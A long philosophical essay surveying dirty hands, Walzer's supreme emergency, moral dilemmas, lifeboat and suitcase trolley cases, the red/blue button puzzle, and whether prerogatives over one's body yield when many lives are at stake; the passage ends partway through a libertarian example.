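In one of Walzer's examples, a good candidate can win an important election only by promising school building contracts to a dishonest local party boss. In the other, a politician wins office on a promise to end a colonial war. He must then decide whether to authorize the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows the location of bombs hidden in apartment buildings around the capital and set to go off within 24 hours. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, but he gives the order. Walzer thought he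 was right to give it and that he committed a moral crime by doing so. In Walzer's view, we want leaders who have scruples, override them when they must, and know afterward that they have done wrong.

Hare would say that the leader's guilt comes from his useful habit of following firm rules, and doesn't show that he did wrong. Walzer replied that a leader who fully accepted this account would believe himself innocent, and would probably stop feeling guilty. He also discussed giving some members of a firing squad blanks, so that none of them knows whether he fired a fatal shot. If the execution is justified, this spares innocent men some pain. But suppose one of them takes part for some overriding political reason, though he believes the prisoner is innocent. If he takes comfort in the possibility that he fired a blank, he can't have held his belief very seriously.

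The firing squad example shows that guilt can depend on a moral belief and not just on an inhibition, but it doesn't show that the belief is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, Kai Nielsen called the idea of dirty hands a conceptual confusion. In his view, a leader who faces two evils should choose the lesser, and the guilt he will feel doesn't mean he has done wrong.

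Nagel's essay raises another difficulty for Walzer, whose leader is supposed to sacrifice his moral integrity. Replying to the charge that absolutists care too much about their own purity, Nagel said that no one could be justified in making this sacrifice, because if the act were justified, he would preserve his integrity by doing it. Walzer can reply that the leader made the best choice and still wronged the prisoner. But many threshold deontologists would accept both judgments and disagree with Walzer only about whether the leader is guilty of a crime or should feel something milder, such as the tragic remorse that Johnson thinks appropriate for Janik.

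### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (Walzer 1977), Walzer argued that a political community may override the rights of innocent people in a supreme emergency, when a danger is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the enslavement or extermination of a people. An ordinary military defeat is not enough. Even in a supreme emergency, the community may attack the innocent only if it has no other way to fight and win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Walzer later limited dirty hands to dangers of this kind, which would rule out the deal with the party boss.

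Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities in the Second World War. In November 1940, after a German raid on Coventry, Bomber Command told its crews to aim at the center of a city. By early 1942 its orders were to aim at built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories, in order to destroy civilian morale. Crews at the time could not bomb precisely anyway. A 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that managed to attack their targets dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. Walzer puts the number of Germans killed at about 300,000, most of them civilians.

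Walzer thought this policy was defensible only from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, when Hitler's armies were winning everywhere and bombers were Britain's only offensive weapon, and he considered it murder even then. He described the decision as a wager of a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil", a Nazi victory. In July 1942 Winston Churchill said that Soviet successes and America's entry into the war had opened other possibilities. Walzer thought the bombing of cities should have stopped then, but it went on until the spring of 1945, and most of the victims died after the emergency was over. Defenders of the later raids said the bombing would save lives overall by ending the war sooner. Walzer doubted this and thought it would not justify the killing even if true.

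It is unclear how likely the raids had to be to prevent a German victory. Walzer declined to estimate how likely they were to do so, and crews who missed their targets by five miles may not have made a German victory much less likely. He answered that a leader who has sought the best advice and looked for alternatives still has to place a bet. That might excuse an honest mistake, but a leader who kills thousands of civilians for a very small chance of success needs a stronger defense.

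Walzer also struggled to explain why communities may do this when individuals may not. A person can't kill innocent bystanders to save his own life. If a nation may do so only because it saves more people than it kills, a large nation would have more license than a small one, which he doubted. He fell back on the claim that we can live in a world where murderers sometimes kill individuals, but a world where whole peoples are enslaved or massacred is unbearable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he tends to conflate the survival of a community's members with the survival of its way of life. Conquered peoples have often changed how they live and managed to cope.

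### Duties that nobody could meet

Many philosophers think that the idea of a choice with no right option is incoherent. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp tells Sophie that she must choose which of her two children will live, and that both will die if she refuses. Suppose that she ought to save the first child, that she ought to save the second, and that she can't save both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* shows how a contradiction follows from two common principles:

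1. If someone ought to do A and ought to do B, she ought to do both A and B.
2. If someone ought to do something, she can do it.

The first principle implies that Sophie ought to save both children, and the second then implies that she can, but we have supposed that she can't. Defenders of moral dilemmas therefore have to reject at least one principle. Williams rejected the first, and the logician E. J. Lemmon rejected the second.

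Nagel said that a moral blind alley contradicts only the second principle, that "ought" implies "can". But the agent he described does wrong whether or not he does X. That makes X both required and forbidden, which most logicians of obligation rule out whether or not they accept that "ought" implies "can". They can derive this from two claims that look true by definition: whatever is required is permitted, and whatever is permitted is not forbidden. Nagel would have to deny one of them. He could deny the first, but it is much stranger to say that an act may be required without being permitted than to say that people sometimes have duties they can't meet. Walzer has the same problem if he means that the leader ought to order the torture and, in the same sense, ought not to.

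The rules need not be inconsistent. The philosopher Ruth Marcus proposed that a set of rules is consistent if people can always obey all of them in some possible world. Leaders could both refuse to torture and protect their citizens in a world where nobody planted bombs. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this doesn't help someone who faces the conflict in our world.

Opponents of dilemmas say that Sophie's only duty is to save one child or the other. We think the same about a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning people, and don't accuse her of wrongdoing whichever she saves. This answer is plausible when the two duties are of the same kind. Walzer's leader has duties of different kinds, so an opponent must say that one overrides the other. Absolutists and threshold deontologists disagree about which one does.

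Whether every option can be wrong also depends on what "wrong" means. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, considers only dilemmas in which whatever the agent does is an appropriate ground for blame or guilt. He notes that the less we mean by "wrong", the less it matters whether dilemmas exist. If we mean only that someone will have a complaint, we can say without contradiction that Jim may well do wrong whether or not he shoots. It is hard to believe that he deserves condemnation either way, since he arrived in the town by accident. The logical objection applies to this stronger claim, because condemning Jim implies that he ought to have done something else.

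### What the agent should do

Even if the view is coherent, telling Jim that both options are wrong doesn't help him decide what to do. Walzer avoids this objection because he says which option the agent should take. The objection applies more to Nagel, who thinks some choices may leave no honorable course. Williams doubted that someone in Jim's position would have time to reason his way to a decision. He thought people in such situations very often just act, and suspected that this is usually a good thing.

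One reply is that moral guidance covers more than the choice between two acts. Someone who believes he will be guilty of murder even if he saves a city has a strong reason to keep looking for alternatives and to stop killing as soon as the emergency ends. He also has duties afterward. Walzer mentions Robert Nozick's suggestion that a person who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may have a duty to make reparations. Basil the Great, a fourth-century bishop, thought soldiers who had killed in war should perhaps abstain from communion for three years. In Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, revolutionaries kill for their cause and then accept execution. Walzer found this punishment extreme but preferred it to leaving a politician alone with his conscience, because a politician who suffers only privately sets his own penalty.

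The families of the dead and the public can still receive an apology. Churchill never admitted that the bombing was wrong. After the war the government did not give Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, the peerage that other well-known commanders received. Walzer thought this snub did a little to reaffirm the rules of war, but that Harris had a legitimate complaint because his superiors had approved what he did. Walzer wrote that it would have been better if Churchill had told the country what wrong had been done for its survival. Churchill could have praised the crews' courage while insisting that nobody could take pride in what they had done.

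This is real guidance, but other deontologists can offer most of it. A driver who swerves through a garden fence to avoid a child should apologize and pay for the fence, although she did nothing wrong. Cook likewise allows that someone who rightly breaks a constraint may owe amends. So the duty to make amends doesn't show that the agent is guilty.

Jim also can't settle his choice by considering guilt and repair, because he will have something to answer for either way. If he shoots, he will have to face the dead man's family. If he refuses, the other captives' relatives can truthfully tell him that he could have prevented the captives' deaths. He needs to know which would be worse, and he can't learn that from the prospect of making amends to one family or to many.

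## Whether it matters that everyone in the group is at risk

Jim is easier to forgive than the surgeon in Transplant because his victim would have died anyway and the captives want him to shoot. One could conclude that a group in danger may sacrifice a member whenever all of them would otherwise die, or whenever all of them would have agreed to it beforehand. Either condition can hold without the other, since a man can be doomed without having agreed to anything, and people can sensibly agree to a sacrifice even though one of them would have survived without it.

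### The plank, the boat and the cave

The oldest of these cases comes from Carneades, a Greek philosopher of the second century BC. Two shipwrecked sailors swim toward a plank that can hold only one. The first reaches it, and the second pushes him off and lets him drown. Francis Bacon thought the push was justifiable. Lord Coleridge, in *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), answered that if Bacon meant a man may save himself by killing an innocent neighbor, this was certainly not the law.

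The first sailor, however, would live if the second left him alone, so one man survives either way and the push only decides which. But if both men are already clinging to the plank and it is sinking under them, both will drown unless one leaves it. A push then means that one man lives instead of none.

Coleridge was judging a real killing. On July 5, 1884, a storm left four English sailors adrift in an open boat. Twenty days later the captain, Thomas Dudley, killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, with Edwin Stephens's agreement, and the survivors ate him. The jury found that there was no appreciable chance of saving anyone except by killing someone for the others to eat. It found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten Parker, and that Parker, who was much weaker, would probably have died first. But it saw no greater need to kill him than to kill any of the three men.

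Coleridge argued that the killing would have been useless whether a ship came the next day or never came. But it probably kept the men alive until a ship came a few days later. He made a better argument when he asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" The defense would have let the people who benefit from a killing decide when it was necessary, and these men had chosen the youngest and weakest person in the boat, who was least able to resist. Coleridge added that a captain may have a duty to die for his crew. The court found both men guilty of murder, and the Crown reduced their death sentences to six months in prison.

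Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949) describes a fictional case in which the victim had at least discussed the plan. A landslide traps five explorers in a cave. They learn by radio that rescue is at least ten days away and that they will probably starve first. One of them, Roger Whetmore, proposes that they throw dice to choose someone to kill and eat. He changes his mind before the throw and wants to wait another week. The others throw for him anyway, he loses, and they kill him.

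Fuller used the story to have five imaginary judges disagree about what law is. One of them points out that ten workmen died digging the explorers out, and asks why society may sacrifice ten lives to save five men if the men may not sacrifice one to save four. But the workmen had taken a dangerous job, and nobody planned to use their deaths to save the explorers.

### Killing someone who will die anyway

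Deontologists who distinguish hastening a death from causing one would permit the killing in the lifeboat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also applies their view to a man who is about to fall to his death and is dragging his rescuer down by a rope. On this view, the rescuer may cut the rope because the man will die whatever the rescuer does. The view also permits killing one conjoined twin for organs the other needs when both would otherwise die.

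The means principle divides the cases differently. Cutting the rope doesn't use the falling man as a means, since the rescuer would be better off if the man weren't there. Eating Parker does use him as a means. Soldiers also use a comrade this way if they throw him onto the enemy's barbed wire and climb over his body because they would all die otherwise.

| Case | Would the victim die anyway? | Does the plan use his body? | Hastening view | Means principle |
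|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plank with one man safely on it | no | no | forbids | doesn't apply |
| Plank sinking under both men | yes | no | permits | permits |
| Falling man on a rope | yes | no | permits | permits |
| Lifeboat | yes | yes | permits | forbids |
| Barbed wire | yes | yes | permits | forbids |

In the first case, a defender of the means principle needs some other reason to condemn the second sailor. She can say that nothing justifies a killing that saves no more lives than it takes.

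A defender of the hastening view has to say how close to death the victim must be, because every killing hastens a death. Few people would let a surgeon cut up a man with six months to live to save five patients. The defender could require that the same danger threaten both the victim and the people his death would save. That would permit the killing in the lifeboat and forbid the surgeon's, and it would explain why it matters that the whole group is at risk. But it's unclear why sharing a danger with others should leave a man less protected than having a fatal illness of his own.

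It is also not quite true that Parker would have died anyway. He would probably have died if the men had killed nobody, but he might have lived if they had killed Brooks, the fourth sailor. The same was true of everyone in the boat. So the fact that all four were doomed might justify killing someone, but it can't justify killing Parker rather than Dudley. This difficulty doesn't arise in Foot's cave, where only one man is blocking the exit.

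Critics of the means principle say that it does very little for the victim. If the men spare Parker, he gains a few miserable days, and then all four die. A defender can reply that we respect people's claims to their bodies even when they have little time left. A doctor may not take a dying patient's heart an hour early without his consent, even if that hour is worth little to him and the heart could save someone else. This widely shared judgment suggests that being doomed isn't enough to cancel a person's claim against others' use of his body. The judgment is less decisive when everyone will die unless someone violates that claim.

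### What drawing lots adds

Dudley had suggested drawing lots, but Brooks refused, nobody asked Parker, and they never did it. A fair draw would have given each man a one-in-four chance of being killed, compared with near-certain death if they killed no one. It would also have met part of Coleridge's objection, since the strong could not have picked the weak. The men would still have decided for themselves that it was time to kill someone.

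Coleridge mentions an American decision that sailors had no right to throw passengers overboard to save themselves, because the proper way to choose the victims was by ballot. He agrees with the result but finds the reason strange, and he is right to if the idea is that a ballot makes killing permissible. A gang that chooses its victim at random has no more right to kill him than one that chooses out of spite, and the computer in the survival lottery also chooses at random. A draw makes the selection fair once something else has made selecting someone permissible.

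Consent might make the difference. The means principle forbids using people without their consent, so it need not forbid killing a sailor who has agreed to a draw, lost, and still accepts the result. Whetmore is a harder case because he withdrew. His companions could say that he proposed the plan and that they had relied on him. But a man who promises his brother a kidney can change his mind on the way to the operating room. He may owe his brother an apology, but it would still be wrong for his brother to have the surgeon take the kidney by force.

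Suppose instead that Whetmore had withdrawn only after losing. He would have been willing to survive through someone else's death, but not to die so that the others could survive. That would seriously wrong the other four, who ran a risk for his benefit. Whether they may then kill him depends on whether an agreement can give others an irrevocable right to a person's body. Most of us think that someone who agrees to give up a kidney may still change his mind, and it would be odd to deny this when he has agreed to give up his life.

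When nobody has asked the victim, people often say that he would have agreed. David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent*, sets out the obvious worry that giving consent is something a person must actually do. If you complain that I used your property, I can answer by showing that you gave me permission, but not by showing only that you would have. Enoch nonetheless thinks hypothetical consent can matter when the concern is whether a person's treatment fits his own deepest commitments. A doctor who operates on an unconscious patient has good reason to ask what he would have wanted, but it is much less clear that this reasoning allows her to use his body for someone else.

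### Three people in suitcases

Kacper Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, describes a case in which a sacrifice is in everyone's interest and nobody can be asked. Three people are each shut in a suitcase. A trolley is heading for two of the suitcases, and the third is on a footbridge above the track. Someone has shuffled the suitcases, so no one knows who is where. You can pull a lever that topples the suitcase on the bridge onto the track, killing the person inside and stopping the trolley.

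If you do nothing, two of the three will die, so each person's risk of death is 2/3. If you topple the suitcase, one will die, and each person's risk falls to 1/3. So all three have reason to want you to topple it. Yet if you could see that A was on the bridge, this would be Footbridge with smaller numbers, and most deontologists would forbid it.

Not everyone in this group is doomed, because the person on the bridge will live if you do nothing. The hastening view therefore does not permit you to kill him. The argument for toppling the suitcase depends only on what is good for each person given what anyone knows. Caspar Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, argues that we should do what we expect to be best for everybody. His version has six suitcases. *Informed consent and the suitcase trolley problem* explains that one of his arguments is that each of the six people would tell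 you to push if you could ask them.

A deontologist has her own reason to agree. Nozick defended constraints partly on the ground that a person sacrificed for others gets no greater good in return. Here everyone gets a much better chance of living in return, before anyone is sacrificed.

### The trouble with answering yes

Suppose a deontologist says that you should topple the suitcase when nobody knows who is in it, but not once you can see that A is inside. Kowalczyk shows that this position faces a problem when you learn who is in the suitcase partway through the action. In his first variant, the lever is rusty, so you must push it from 12:00 until the trolley arrives at 13:15. By 13:00 everyone will have peeked out, and if you stop then, the person on the bridge will be mildly traumatized by realizing how close he came to dying.

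At 12:00, pushing is best for everyone, so she starts. At 13:00, she sees who is on the bridge, and pushing is no longer in that person's interest, so she stops. The trolley kills the other two. Her attempt has only traumatized the survivor, which she could have predicted at 12:00.

She might therefore decide never to start, because she knows she would stop. But Kowalczyk then changes the case. The lever now works instantly, and she can push it at 12:00 or wait until 13:00. If she pushes it at 12:00, the two survivors must listen to an hour of screaming. Pushing it at 13:00 would spare them this and leave no one worse off. But she knows that by then she would refuse, so she pushes it at 12:00 and the survivors suffer needlessly. She has also deliberately avoided learning whom she is killing.

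Milder views have the same problem. Kieran Setiya thinks that you may push or refrain when the suitcases are closed, but must refrain when you can see inside. His view therefore allows someone to start pushing the rusty lever and then requires her to stop once she sees who is inside. Caspar Hare thinks that you must push when the suitcases are closed and may do either when they are open, so his view also allows her to start pointlessly and then stop. Knowing who is in a suitcase is also a matter of degree. Hare imagines a red ear sticking out through a crack in the suitcase, and it's hard to believe that seeing one more feature could make the push wrong.

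According to Kowalczyk, Thomson once held a view that avoids these problems. In *The Realm of Rights*, she allowed an exception to the ban on killing when it was once to everyone's advantage that one member of the group should later die, and all that has changed is that we now know which one. On this view you wait until 13:00 and then push, even though you can see A.

Kowalczyk objects that this makes distant history matter too much. Suppose you foresaw in 1990 that A, B and C would be in this position in 2020, but not who would be on the bridge. Thomson's exception would let you kill A in 2020, but if you had also foreseen that A would be on the bridge, you would have to let the other two die. That is hard to believe. The exception would also mean that we can't be sure pushing the man in Footbridge is wrong until we have checked whether the push would once have been good for everyone.

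The best reply is to require an actual agreement. If A, B and C really had agreed at noon that you should topple whoever turned out to be on the bridge, it would be clear why the past matters, because promises always make it matter. No forecast made in 1990 would count, and we could safely assume that the man in Footbridge had agreed to nothing. But A may withdraw his consent at 13:00, as Whetmore withdrew his, and then the agreement may not be enough. The reply also implies that the woman at the lever must leave it alone when nobody can ask the people in the suitcases.

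### The trouble with answering no

Someone who refuses to touch the lever avoids all of this, but she turns down a choice that would halve everyone's risk of death. Kowalczyk also argues that she can't consistently help people one at a time. He adds a second track with its own trolley and footbridge, where all three suitcases contain sand. Button *a* moves A to the matching position on the second track and topples whatever is on the second bridge, which stops the second trolley. A will then die only if he was on the bridge, so his risk falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and nobody else's risk changes. Buttons *b* and *c* do the same for B and C.

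It seems clear that you should press *a* rather than nothing, since this helps A and affects no one else. For the same reason, pressing *a* and *b* is better than pressing *a* alone, and pressing all three is better still. But if you press all three, one person falls from a bridge and two live, just as if you had pulled the lever. If pulling the lever is worse than doing nothing, then pressing all three buttons appears to be worse than doing nothing too, which makes the ranking circular.

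To show that the circle does harm, Kowalczyk replaces the buttons with a timer that you can stop at any of four times.

| When you stop the timer | Who moves to the second track | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | nobody | 2/3 each, and the survivor is mildly traumatized |
| 12:30 | A, B and C | 1/3 each |
| 13:00 | A and B | 1/3 for A and B, 2/3 for C |
| 13:30 | A | 1/3 for A, 2/3 for B and C |
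| Never | nobody | 2/3 each |

If the timer is still running at 13:30, you should stop it for A's sake. Knowing this at 13:00, you should stop it then, because that helps B and makes no difference to the others. Knowing that, you should stop it at 12:30 for C's sake. So at 12:00 you are choosing between stopping it at once and moving all three people half an hour later. If moving all three is as wrong as pulling the lever, you must stop it at once. The two people on the track then die and the survivor is traumatized, though you could have spared him the trauma by letting the timer run out.

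A defender of the means principle can deny that pressing the three buttons is the same as pulling the lever. When you pull the lever, the others survive only because someone's suitcase falls in front of the trolley. On the second track, sand would have stopped it. If A is on the first bridge and you press only *b* and *c*, sand falls and A, B and C all live. You don't need A's body to save B and C, so you press *a* only for A's sake, as a surgeon might offer him a risky operation. The defender can therefore permit pressing all three buttons, forbid pulling the lever, and stop the timer at 12:30 without traumatizing anybody.

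Kowalczyk would say that this shows more concern for causal structure than for people, and the reply is awkward because the buttons and the lever give every person the same chance of dying in a falling suitcase. But a deontologist who accepts the verdict on Loop already thinks that a difference in causal structure can matter, so the suitcases give her no new reason to abandon that view. Someone who objects to killing in general, rather than to using people, cannot give this reply. She might permit each button because it benefits the one person it affects, but she then has to explain why the certainty that one of the three will die matters when you pull the lever and not when you press the buttons.

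The same distinction answers an argument in *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, an online essay that defends Kowalczyk's conclusion. In its example, nine of ten unconscious patients have a fatal disease, and a doctor can't tell which nine. A drug would cure the nine but kill the healthy patient. The doctor should surely treat all ten, and the essay's challenge is to explain how this differs from the trolley case. It differs because the healthy patient's death does nothing to cure the others.

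One could also question the claim that pulling the lever is better for everyone. It isn't better for the person on the bridge, who will certainly die if you pull it and certainly live if you don't. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe that person, so "better for everyone in expectation" has no definite meaning until we choose a description. Kowalczyk answers that we can use real chances instead of ignorance. Suppose you must commit to pulling the lever before a truly random machine shuffles the suitcases. Nobody is on the bridge yet, so nobody can already be losing by your decision. This answer is convincing for the case with the machine. But once the shuffle is over, someone is already sitting safely on the bridge, and a deontologist can say that he has a claim against you even though neither of you knows who he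 is.

### When everyone can see who is doomed

Kowalczyk has another case that bears directly on killing the doomed, this one without any uncertainty. One person is on the bridge and two are on the track, and you can see all three, A, B and C, throughout. They change places every hour, so A is on the bridge first, then B, then C, then A again. At each stage before the last, you can walk away or wait half an hour and push whoever is on the bridge. Walking away stops the shuffling and lets the trolley kill the two on the track. If you walk away at the start, A is mildly traumatized.

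If you wait until C is on the bridge and then don't push him, A will take his place and the trolley will kill B and C. C is doomed either way, and pushing him would save B, so someone who permits killing the doomed when it helps others and harms nobody should push. But half an hour earlier you could have walked away and C would have lived. The constraint required you to walk away then, because you would have avoided killing him. The same reasoning applies to B and then to A, so you should walk away at the start, which leaves B and C to die and A traumatized. B and C would also have died if you had waited to the end, but A would have been fine.

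The obvious place to challenge this argument is the last push. C is doomed only because you let the shuffling continue when you could have stopped it while he was safe. Thomson's poisoner can't gain permission to kill by creating the danger himself, and a deontologist can similarly say that you may not treat C as doomed when you helped to doom him. You would then leave C alone, and the earlier steps of the argument would no longer follow. The drawback is that B dies too, although killing C would have saved B and left C no worse off. This restriction doesn't apply to the lifeboat case, because Dudley and Stephens hadn't sunk their own ship.

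These replies are piecemeal, and in *Duty and Doubt* a deontologist concedes that deontologists have offered no systematic account of how to decide with imperfect information, whereas consequentialism fits easily with the standard theory. But consequentialists still have to show that the cases support them when people know their positions. In those cases, the people most likely to be sacrificed might well not have agreed beforehand. A very heavy man who often crosses footbridges has good reason to reject a policy of pushing heavy men, and healthy people have good reason to reject a policy of harvesting organs. Saying that they would have agreed if they hadn't known their weight or health appeals to a consent even more remote than Parker's.

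### The red and blue buttons

In late April 2026, a puzzle about a much larger group spread across social media. According to Pirate Wires' *Which button would you press* (2026), it came from Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why. Everyone in the world votes in private by pressing a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. If fewer than half do, only those who pressed red survive.

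| | Most people press blue | Most people press red |
|---|---|---|
| You press blue | you live | you die |
| You press red | you live | you die in neither case, so you live |

Red is therefore safe for you whatever other people do. Steven Conway, a games scholar, writes in Open Forum's *Them or us?* that self-interest leads to red and that this is the Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Everyone pressing red meets that definition, but so does everyone pressing blue, since a single person who switched would gain nothing. Nobody dies in either case, because people die only when some press blue and too few join them.

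Unlike the sailors, these voters are in no danger until they vote. Pressing red also doesn't use anyone's body. But "everyone" includes small children and people who misunderstand the question, so some will press blue whatever the rest decide.

Suppose a voter cares about every life equally, including her own, and that her vote doesn't affect how anyone else votes. There are 2*m* other voters, so the total is odd and a tie is impossible. If fewer than *m* of the others press blue, pressing blue kills her and saves nobody. If more than *m* do, everyone lives whatever she presses. Her vote decides the result only when exactly *m* of the others press blue, and then pressing blue saves all *m* of them.

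If she thinks every number of blue votes from 0 to 2*m* is equally likely, each has a probability of 1/(2*m* + 1). There are *m* numbers below *m*, so pressing blue gives her a chance of dying of

*m* × 1/(2*m* + 1) ≈ 0.5.

The expected number of other people she saves is

1/(2*m* + 1) × *m* ≈ 0.5.

With eight billion voters, she has about one chance in eight billion of saving four billion people. That is an expected gain of half a life, which equals the expected loss from an even chance of her own death. An impartial voter with these expectations therefore has no reason to prefer either button.

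Other expectations give different answers. In general, blue is better for her when the probability that her vote is decisive, multiplied by *m*, is greater than the probability that blue falls short without her.

| Share of others she expects to press blue | Her chance of dying if she presses blue | Others saved on average | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | equal |
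| Anything from 40% to 80% | 0.25 | 1.25 | blue |
| Anything from 20% to 60% | 0.75 | 1.25 | blue |
| 90% chance of 0–40%, 10% chance of 40–60% | 0.95 | 0.25 | red |
| Anything from 60% to 80% | 0 | 0 | equal |

In the third row, she should press blue even though she expects it to lose, because there is a good chance of a close vote. If she is confident that blue will lose badly, she should press red. If she is confident that it will win easily, her choice makes no difference to anyone.

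YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) asked Americans the question in early May. Blue got 64% and red 19%, while 17% weren't sure. When YouGov asked other respondents the same question with yellow replacing blue and purple replacing red, 62% chose yellow and 24% purple. The colors may have mattered to some people, since 49% of Republicans chose blue and 63% chose yellow, although both groups of Republicans were small. If people voted as they answered, blue would win comfortably and pressing it would carry almost no risk. But respondents risked nothing by answering blue, and its share could be much lower if people believed that they might die.

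Most people give their own lives more weight than strangers' lives, and a deontologist who believes in prerogatives thinks this is permissible. If every share of people pressing blue is equally likely, giving your own life even slightly more weight makes red the better choice. If you expect the share to be between 40% and 80%, with each value equally likely, the expected number of other people you save by pressing blue is five times your own chance of dying. Red is then better only if you count your own life as worth more than five others. Even in this second case, a prerogative may permit you to press red.

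A prior agreement would help here without requiring anyone's sacrifice. If everyone agreed to press red and did so, nobody would die, and each person would be safe even if the others broke their word. But anyone who pressed blue by mistake would die. An agreement to press blue requires each person to trust the others, but it saves everybody, including those who break it, as long as more than half keep it.

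## Whether human survival can override a person's freedom over their own body and life

A voter who presses red to protect herself relies on a prerogative, and so does someone who refuses to let others use her body to stay alive. The best-known defense of that refusal comes from Thomson (1971), in *A Defense of Abortion*. In her thought experiment, you wake up connected to an unconscious violinist who has a fatal kidney ailment. Only you have the right blood type to help him, so the Society of Music Lovers has kidnapped you and plugged his circulation into yours. He will recover if you stay connected for nine months, but he will die if you unplug yourself.

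Thomson used the violinist case against the argument that abortion is wrong because a fetus's right to life outweighs a woman's right to decide what happens in her own body. She granted for the sake of discussion that a fetus is a person. If the argument were right, you would have to stay in bed connected to the violinist for nine months, nine years or the rest of your life, which Thomson expected readers to find outrageous. She suggested that a right to life is only a right not to be killed unjustly. It doesn't include a right to use someone else's kidneys, so unplugging yourself kills the violinist but does him no injustice.

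If the violinist needed your kidneys for only an hour, and the hour wouldn't affect your health, Thomson thought you ought to let him use them and that refusing would be indecent. She still denied that he would have a right to use them, because she found it shocking that anyone's rights should fade as they get harder to respect. She thought that if you refused, you would be callous but not unjust, like a boy who eats his own box of chocolates in front of his little brother and gives him none.

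### From one life to a billion

Thomson varied the length of the sacrifice but not the number of people it would save. Suppose the violinist's blood, once your kidneys have cleaned it for nine months, is the only cure for a plague that would otherwise kill a billion people. Nine months is about 6,500 hours, so you would give up roughly a fortieth of a second for each life. If decency requires you to give an hour to save one life, it is hard to see how you could decently refuse. You could object that all the hours come from one life, and that you wouldn't owe 6,500 hours to save 6,500 people. That is plausible for 6,500 people but much less so for a billion.

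Thomson's point about rights doesn't depend on how many people are in need. If one dying man's need gives him no right to your kidneys, a billion people's needs don't give any of them such a right either. She could therefore say that your refusal would be monstrous without being unjust. Thomson thought one might argue for laws requiring minimal decency, but laws requiring large sacrifices for strangers would be highly improper. It's unclear whether anyone may force you to stay in bed to save a billion people, because staying may be both minimally decent and a large sacrifice.

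Ariel Simnegar raised the question of force in *The meat eater problem*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Richard Yetter Chappell, the consequentialist who devised the new paradox about constraints, places a very high value in his work on letting people make their own reproductive decisions. Simnegar asked him when the stakes would be high enough to override one. In the example, Alice is pregnant and intends to have an abortion, but we know that her son Bob, if she had him, would save a billion lives by preventing a nuclear war. Simnegar asked whether it would be right to force her to give birth, and also asked about forcing Hitler's mother to have an abortion.

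Chappell replied that he favors coercion if we can stipulate that it would have the best consequences overall. Like Hare, he answers differently for real life, where he said he has a "very strong practical presumption" that liberal options lead to better results on average, once we account for our uncertainty and fallibility.

The small chance that any particular child will turn out to be Bob isn't enough to justify the presumption. If officials force ten million births and one of the children prevents the war, they save an average of 100 lives per birth. A better defense is that nobody could distinguish Bob from a child who would grow up to start the war. If the officials' predictions are no better than guesses, a war is as likely as before, and ten million women have suffered for nothing. Officials might also use the power to force births for their own purposes. Simnegar's stipulation removes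 both problems, leaving a consequentialist no reason to spare Alice unless her suffering outweighs a billion deaths.

### Thresholds for prerogatives

A deontologist might also agree that Alice should have the baby. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is as plausible that prerogatives give way at a threshold as that constraints do. It cites a 2012 essay by Moore and a 2018 chapter by Brennan, *The Structure of Thresholds for Options* ("options" is another name for prerogatives). Without a threshold, it would not be wrong to refuse to give a drop of blood that would save humanity. Thomson's one-hour case suggests that prerogatives have limits, since you ought to give up the hour to save even one person. The threshold presumably rises with the size of the sacrifice, though a particular number is no easier to justify here than for constraints.

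Even if Alice has a duty to give birth, it doesn't follow that others may force her to. Forcing her would use her body without her consent, and the constraint against that may still apply after she has lost her prerogative to refuse. If she loses the prerogative at 1,000 lives and the constraint stops applying at a million, then between those numbers she has a duty to give birth, but others may not force her.

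| Lives that depend on the birth | May Alice refuse? | May others force her? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | yes | no |
| 1,000 to 999,999 | no | no |
| 1,000,000 or more | no | yes |

With 50,000 lives at stake, it would be wrong for Alice to refuse and also wrong for others to force her. Kamm's remark about drafting soldiers suggests that, in other cases, force can become permissible before refusal becomes wrong. A country at war may need 10,000 soldiers out of a million young people. Perhaps none of them has a duty to volunteer while the rest stay at home, but the government may still draft some of them by a fair lottery. Alice's burden can't be assigned by lottery because only she can give birth to Bob.

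Libertarian deontologists would answer "no" in every row of the last column. According to the encyclopedia, they hold that a person who fails to help you isn't using you, so you have no right to her help. If people did have an enforceable right to help, someone who could best aid three strangers by coercing two others would have a duty to coerce them. On this view, Alice may have some duty to the billion, but her right not to be coerced overrides it.

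This argument shows that enforceable duties to help would sometimes justify coercion. Many people accept this when they support taxes for hospitals. They can still think that forcing someone through a pregnancy is far worse than taxing her. But a libertarian needs the much stronger claim that no number of lives could justify it, and that claim is hardest to believe when a billion people will die.

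The libertarian writer Stephan Kinsella, in *Libertarian Answer Man*, answers a reader who worried that libertarian ethics might not allow humanity to survive. In the reader's example, a cataclysm has killed everyone except ten people. Nine are asleep in a house where gas is leaking, and the tenth notices the leak. If he leaves them to die, he violates nobody's property rights, and humanity will end with him.

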